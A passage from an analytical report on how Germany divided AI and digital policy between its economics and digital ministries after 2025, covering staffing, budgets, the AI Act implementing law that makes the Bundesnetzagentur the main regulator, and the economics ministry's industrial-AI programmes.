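The economics ministry supplied about 9 percent of the roughly 546 posts. The government did not make clear whether the main figures include the support posts, but the economics ministry's rate was between 10 and 12 percent either way, close to the quota. The transport ministry's rate was only about 4 percent. The quota was apparently less fixed than the decree suggests. The government told parliament that the agreements had settled the details "according to technical considerations".

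The loss of 48 posts is modest given the length of the decree's list. When the BMWK gave up telecommunications and part of digital policy in 2022, 38 people left. The 48 posts include any that dealt with better regulation, so fewer than 48 may have dealt with digital policy. But the figure leaves out the posts that went to the research ministry with space, innovation policy and games, so it understates the economics ministry's total loss.

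In June 2025 the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Einwilligung des Haushaltsausschusses in die Ausbringung von Planstellen und Stellen* (2025) asked the Bundestag's budget committee to approve 150 new posts for the BMDS, three times as many as the economics ministry later supplied. All but 13 were for the BMDS's leadership and central services. The same request included 17 new posts for the BMWE in units for economic security and the arms industry, which suggests that Reiche's ministry expected its work to grow in those areas.

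The BMDS was slow to become fully operational. It relied on other ministries' IT until the end of March 2026, and on 30 April it still had 109 vacancies, 13 of them in the directorate that deals with digital policy and AI.

### The argument over where AI belongs

The digital industry association Bitkom was the most persistent advocate of a digital ministry. In November 2024, it described how the government had scattered its digital responsibilities (Bitkom, 2024). The BMWK was responsible for the digital economy, start-ups and competition. The interior ministry handled digital administration and cybersecurity, but the finance ministry was responsible for a major project to consolidate federal IT. *Digitalaufsicht und Verwaltungsmodernisierung* (Bitkom, 2025) blamed the independence of German ministries, which makes it hard for them to work together on shared matters.

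Bitkom has an obvious interest in a ministry for its own industry, but its description of the problem is accurate. Its 2025 paper, however, mainly proposed changes to public administration, with agencies under the digital ministry providing shared services to the other ministries. This is a good argument for putting government IT in one place, but a weaker one for moving AI policy, which consists largely of laws, funding and negotiation.

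Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, welcomed the decree the day after Merz signed it and named AI among the subjects the BMDS had gained. Bitkom (2025) also wanted a strong budget for the ministry and new laws checked for their digital effects. Bitkom's *Ausgestaltung des nachgeordneten Bereichs des BMDS* (2025), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register that was still current in June 2026, calls for coordination rights, an adequate budget and strong agencies under the BMDS.

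The Greens, in opposition since May 2025, made a different argument for bundling. In the questions the government answered in July, they complained that sharing the lead among ministries had repeatedly caused Germany to abstain on important digital laws in Brussels or to have no agreed position. They had run the BMWK for more than three years, but they gave no examples.

The AI Act only partly supports their argument, because Germany eventually voted yes and Wissing, who had delayed the decision, was not one of the ministers leading on the Act. In spring 2026, almost a year after the new ministry was created, the Greens were again complaining that responsibilities were unclear and that ministries had not coordinated their positions.

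The bundling was incomplete. In a statement quoted by Kroet, Dirk Freytag, president of the digital economy association BVDW, welcomed the ministry's new responsibilities but said data policy "remains fragmented". The decree supports this, because it expressly leaves the interior ministry's own data policy with that ministry.

In 2025 no organised group seems to have argued for the opposite view, that AI policy should stay close to industrial policy. Altmaier had come closest to it in 2018, when he said his priority for the AI strategy was turning research into products and services. If that is the main purpose of AI policy, there is a good case for leaving it with the ministry that already deals with manufacturers, smaller firms and their energy supply, because that ministry knows which of them could use AI and what is stopping them.

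Wildberger shared much of this view of AI but drew a different conclusion about who should be in charge. In his first budget speech, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger, zum Haushaltsgesetz*, Wildberger (2025) presented AI and digitalisation as a matter of growth and innovation for companies, the *Mittelstand* (Germany's small and medium-sized firms) and start-ups, all traditional clients of the economics ministry.

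The risk for them is that a ministry which also has to modernise the state will put the state's needs first. There was some sign of this at the 2026 Digital Summit. Wildberger described AI as a possible new engine for the economy, but according to Menhard he wanted to invest above all in AI for the public sector.

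## What stayed with the ministry and its AI work under Reiche

Merz's decree listed only what the economics ministry had to give up. The ministry's agencies, budget, programmes and own account of its work give a better idea of what it kept.

The BMWE leads on energy, industry, smaller firms, innovation and the promotion of foreign trade, according to the federal audit court (Bundesrechnungshof) in its *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 09*, a report to the Bundestag's budget committee dated 2 September 2025. The six agencies in its portfolio are the Bundesnetzagentur, the competition authority (Bundeskartellamt), the export control office BAFA, and three scientific institutes for measurement, materials and raw materials.

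The court's list includes innovation, even though the decree had moved the fundamental questions of innovation policy to the research ministry. The ministries were still negotiating the details that September, so the court may partly be describing the BMWE as it was before the transfer. The Bundesnetzagentur stayed with the BMWE and is now Germany's main regulator under the AI Act.

### The law implementing the AI Act

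The BMDS took over drafting the implementing law from the BMWK and BMJ and had its own version ready in September 2025. The Bundestag adopted the law on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). It entered into force on 29 July, almost a year after the EU deadline.

According to the Bundestag, the governing CDU/CSU and Social Democrats voted for the bill in committee, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. The bill's central idea, making the Bundesnetzagentur the main regulator, had come from two ministries of the previous government, one of them led by the Greens.

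Under the text that the Deutscher Bundestag passed, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises every AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. The main assignments are:

| Where the AI system is used | Who supervises it |
| --- | --- |
| Most other sensitive areas, such as critical infrastructure, education and the management of workers | Bundesnetzagentur |
| High-risk uses in law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes | Independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |
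| Products under certain existing EU safety laws | The authorities that already supervise these products |
| Regulated financial services | Mostly BaFin, the federal financial supervisor |
| Public bodies of the federal states | Authorities chosen by each state |
| Journalism and advertising by media companies | Authorities chosen by each state |

The rules also make an odd exception for federal tax authorities. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects one of breaking the AI Act, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can act. If the two do not agree within the time the agency sets, the finance ministry takes over the case and in effect supervises its own tax offices.

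As in the earlier draft, the agency coordinates the other authorities and runs an AI sandbox. It also receives complaints from the public, advises companies (especially smaller ones), and acts as Germany's contact point for the rest of the EU. In a speech that the Bundesregierung published, the BMDS told parliament that the agency was getting an innovation-policy mandate as well as a coordinating one.

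The law does not make the Bundesnetzagentur the default notifying authority, a role the BMWK had planned for it. The Bundestag added a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure and two evaluations of the supervisory structure, the first due within 18 months. The government's bill, as the Bundestag printed it in March, had no sections on either.

Companies may also test high-risk systems under real conditions outside a sandbox if the responsible authority approves their plan. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. The bill originally applied this to sensitive uses such as education, and the Bundestag extended it to AI in regulated products, which matters more to manufacturers.

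Machinery regulators oversee AI inside machinery, and they can ask the Bundesnetzagentur for expert help with difficult cases. A factory-equipment maker may therefore deal with the agency less often than its title of main regulator suggests.

The government rejected a single authority for all AI systems because the necessary treaty with the states would have taken too long. It also rejected supervision by the states alone because they might apply the act differently from one another. It considered having the federal data protection commissioner supervise the most sensitive uses, but preferred to keep as much as possible in one agency.

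Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* called the result pragmatic but warned of a patchwork if the 16 states do not work together. The risk is real for public bodies because each state chooses their supervisor, though a state can assign supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur.

### Two ministries above one regulator

The BMWE oversees the Bundesnetzagentur's staff and organisation, while the BMDS supervises the substance of its work on digital policy. The government confirmed this in a February reply to the AfD, the Bundestag's *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (2026). Neither ministry can give instructions to the chamber for law enforcement and similar uses, which reports to the Bundestag once a year.

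The implementing law gives the BMWE no task of its own. The BMDS can issue detailed rules for the agency's sandbox. The president, the chancellor and Wildberger signed the law, but Reiche did not.

The Bundesnetzagentur's budget is part of the BMWE's section of the federal budget. The 2026 draft set aside about €303 million for the agency, including €204 million for staff. The BMDS does not control these resources, but it has to report to the European Commission on whether the German authorities have enough money and people to enforce the AI Act.

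Staffing could become a problem. On 1 January 2026 the agency had the equivalent of 3,033 full-time staff, but only about 34 worked on supervision under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act combined. The BMWK and the justice ministry had estimated that the AI Act alone would require 129 posts by 2027. When asked whether the agency's budget would grow, the government referred to future budget negotiations.

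The agency's AI Service Desk opened in July 2025. By late January 2026 it had received more than 50,000 page views but only about 90 enquiries, 50 of them from companies. These numbers are a poor guide to the agency's later workload, because most companies did not yet have to deal with a German AI regulator.

The same division applies to data. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) became the German authority for the EU Data Act in May, and the BMDS will evaluate how well this works. The economics ministry's portfolio has gained digital tasks since 2025, although the ministry has lost responsibility for the policy behind them.

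### Why the smaller budget says little about AI

The BMWE's budget fell from €11.1 billion in 2024 to €9.0 billion in 2025 and €8.0 billion in the draft for 2026. Judging by the Bundesrechnungshof's breakdown, the decline is due to something other than the loss of digital policy.

| Million euros | 2024 | 2025 (second government draft) | 2026 (draft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Innovation, technology and new mobility | 4,544 | 4,387 | 4,027 |
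| Smaller firms, start-ups and investment | 1,167 | 1,133 | 1,132 |
| Energy and sustainability | 3,329 | 1,129 | 537 |
| Agencies | 967 | 1,042 | 1,027 |
| Whole budget, including other items | 11,090 | 8,989 | 7,973 |

Between 2024 and 2025, energy and sustainability fell by €2.2 billion, slightly more than the whole budget did. Four changes explain about 90 percent of the next fall, of €1.0 billion:

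- Energy research, worth €486 million, moved to the Climate and Transformation Fund, a separate federal fund.
- The government did not repeat a €200 million capital injection into the shipbuilder Meyer Werft.
- Spending of €166 million under an agreement on development costs ended.
- Climate protection, worth €66 million, moved partly to that fund and partly to another ministry.

Only the last of these has any connection with the 2025 decree, and none concerns digital policy.

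The 2026 draft budget still included €2.1 billion for aviation and space under the BMWE, although the decree had given space to the research ministry, because the two ministries had not yet settled the details. By November 2026 the Bundestag was debating an economics budget of €5.65 billion. The transfer of space may explain much of that further fall.

Digital policy costs little by comparison, since it mostly requires staff to write laws and negotiate. If each of the 48 posts that went to the BMDS cost €100,000 a year, a round figure for illustration, the total would be €4.8 million, or 0.06 percent of the 2026 draft.

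The ministry also spends far more outside its own budget than inside it. For 2026 it was to manage €28.9 billion from the Climate and Transformation Fund and €7.1 billion from a special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality. The audit court complained that this makes the ministry's finances much harder to follow. For example, microelectronics funding moved to the climate fund in 2024, so the ministry's own budget no longer includes the money for chips, on which AI depends.

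### Programmes for industrial AI

The BMWE has focused on what it calls industrial AI, meaning marketable applications for industry that use data from machines, plants and products. Its largest plan is an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI), an EU procedure that lets several states jointly subsidise a technology.

In December 2025 the ministry asked companies and research institutions for project ideas by 21 January 2026, according to Bayern Innovativ's *BMWi launches AI initiative for industry* (2025), whose headline uses the ministry's old abbreviation. The ministry wanted more than €1 billion in funding for fields such as robotics, autonomous production and materials research. A company applying alone needed a project worth more than €50 million, and joint projects generally had to exceed €20 million.

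Few smaller firms could reach the first threshold. Others could join a larger partner's project, but the partner would then have a strong say in its purpose. The call was only a request for ideas, so it is evidence of the ministry's plans, not of its spending.

The ministry's second main instrument is the Industrie 4.0 platform, a network of government, companies and researchers for digital manufacturing. Reiche relaunched it in July 2026 with AI as its priority, according to *Reiche* (2026), an article on a German government-backed portal. The goal is for AI to become a standard part of industrial work by 2030. The steering group includes 17 industrial companies, research institutes and associations. Siemens, SAP, Bosch, Mercedes-Benz, the machine-tool maker Trumpf and the Fraunhofer research organisation are represented.

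The steering group was to have a work schedule by September. The platform will also be open to start-ups and smaller firms, but large companies are prominent among those planning its work. The 2030 goal is hard to test without a definition of "standard". For example, it is unclear whether a factory with one AI camera checking for faulty parts would qualify.

### Where three ministries meet

Several of the BMWE's general programmes also benefit AI companies. *Bilanz nach 12 Monaten*, the ministry's record of its first year under Reiche, lists the Deutschlandfonds, which combines about €30 billion in public money and guarantees with private investment. The fund can finance AI, along with other technologies such as biotechnology and defence. The ministry also runs the EXIST Startup Factories and WIN, a venture capital initiative that had raised about €2.6 billion for young companies.

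Start-up policy is one of the clearer cases of work that stayed with the BMWE, which kept the funding and is working on a start-up strategy with other ministries. The BMDS dropped its planned start-up unit.

Responsibility for test beds is less clearly divided. The BMWE wants to turn its planned test-bed law into a broader federal law on trying out new technologies. The BMDS can write the rules for the AI sandbox, which an agency in the BMWE's portfolio will run. A company with a new delivery robot might need an exemption from traffic rules under the test-bed law and advice on the AI Act through the sandbox.

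All three ministries are involved with data centres, and the BMWE is responsible for the electricity. It plans to seek bids for 12 gigawatts of new power plant capacity in 2026, and has introduced a subsidised industrial electricity price for 2026 to 2028. Its lower electricity tax applies to manufacturing, farming and forestry, which do not normally include data centres. The ministry does not mention data centres in its record.

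The IPCEI also overlaps with the research ministry's work, because it covers foundation models as well as factory applications. The decree leaves room for the BMWE to fund industrial projects, but it will be hard to say which ministry is responsible for a new model trained on factory data.

### Reiche's case for industrial AI

In August 2026, Reiche said, "We probably won't win the race when it comes to large language models" (*Reiche sees industrial AI as offering competitive advantage*, 2026). But she thought Germany was very well placed in AI for machines and factories, because its complex manufacturing produces data that few other countries have. At the Digital Summit in November, she made a similar argument about "physical AI", which connects AI with robots and production processes.

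The concession about language models is realistic. Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026) reported in September that American providers were extending their lead in German companies, which hardly used Chinese AI. The argument about data is also plausible, because a competitor cannot easily copy decades of records from a specialised production line.

It is less clear that Germany can win in industrial AI while losing in language models. If general models from abroad need only a little factory data to control machines well, their developers could take much of the profit. The ministry seems to see this connection, since it included foundation models in its own IPCEI call. Reiche could reply that a German manufacturer can rent a foreign model and still sell the better machine. That works as long as the manufacturer can switch to an affordable alternative when its supplier raises prices or withdraws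 access.

Another weakness is that there is too little computing power, despite plenty of industrial knowledge, according to Euronews' *Wirtschaftsministerin* (2026). Time may also be short. Rhein-Zeitung's *Zeitfenster schließt sich bald* (2026) reported that the government itself saw strong pressure to act in the competition with the United States and China.

Reiche also depends on the BMDS, because her argument rests on industrial data and the decree moved responsibility for the law on data use to that ministry. She can fund companies' use of their own data and bring them together on the Industrie 4.0 platform, but the BMDS leads on the rules for data sharing.

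Reiche said in August that the AI Act provided a good foundation for industrial AI. A month later, Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary for digital affairs, was more critical of regulation, although his ministry is in charge of the act. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026), he warned that Europe was concentrating too much on regulation and falling behind, and called on companies to invest more in AI data centres.

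The difference may be one of emphasis. The BMWE supports the EU's "omnibus" packages, which simplify existing laws, and expects them and other measures to save European businesses up to €15 billion. But the examples it gives are rules on supply chains and sustainability, and the BMDS leads on the package that amends the AI Act. Reiche's general support for fewer rules is therefore weak evidence that her ministry wants a particular exemption for industrial AI.

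### AI in the ministry's first-year record

The ministry's twelve-month record, from spring 2026, gives a different impression of its priorities. AI appears only twice in the text, as one of the technologies the Deutschlandfonds can finance and as a tool for speeding up permits for the hydrogen network. A timeline on the last page lists important decisions on energy, bureaucracy, innovation and investment, including geothermal energy, heating rules and a strategy for the chemical industry, but nothing on AI.

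The IPCEI call had closed more than three months earlier, yet the record mentions IPCEI projects only in connection with hydrogen imports. The record includes several laws that were still in progress, so unfinished work alone cannot explain why the ministry left AI out. More likely, energy prices and bureaucracy mattered more to Reiche in her first year, and AI became more prominent with the relaunch of the Industrie 4.0 platform that July.
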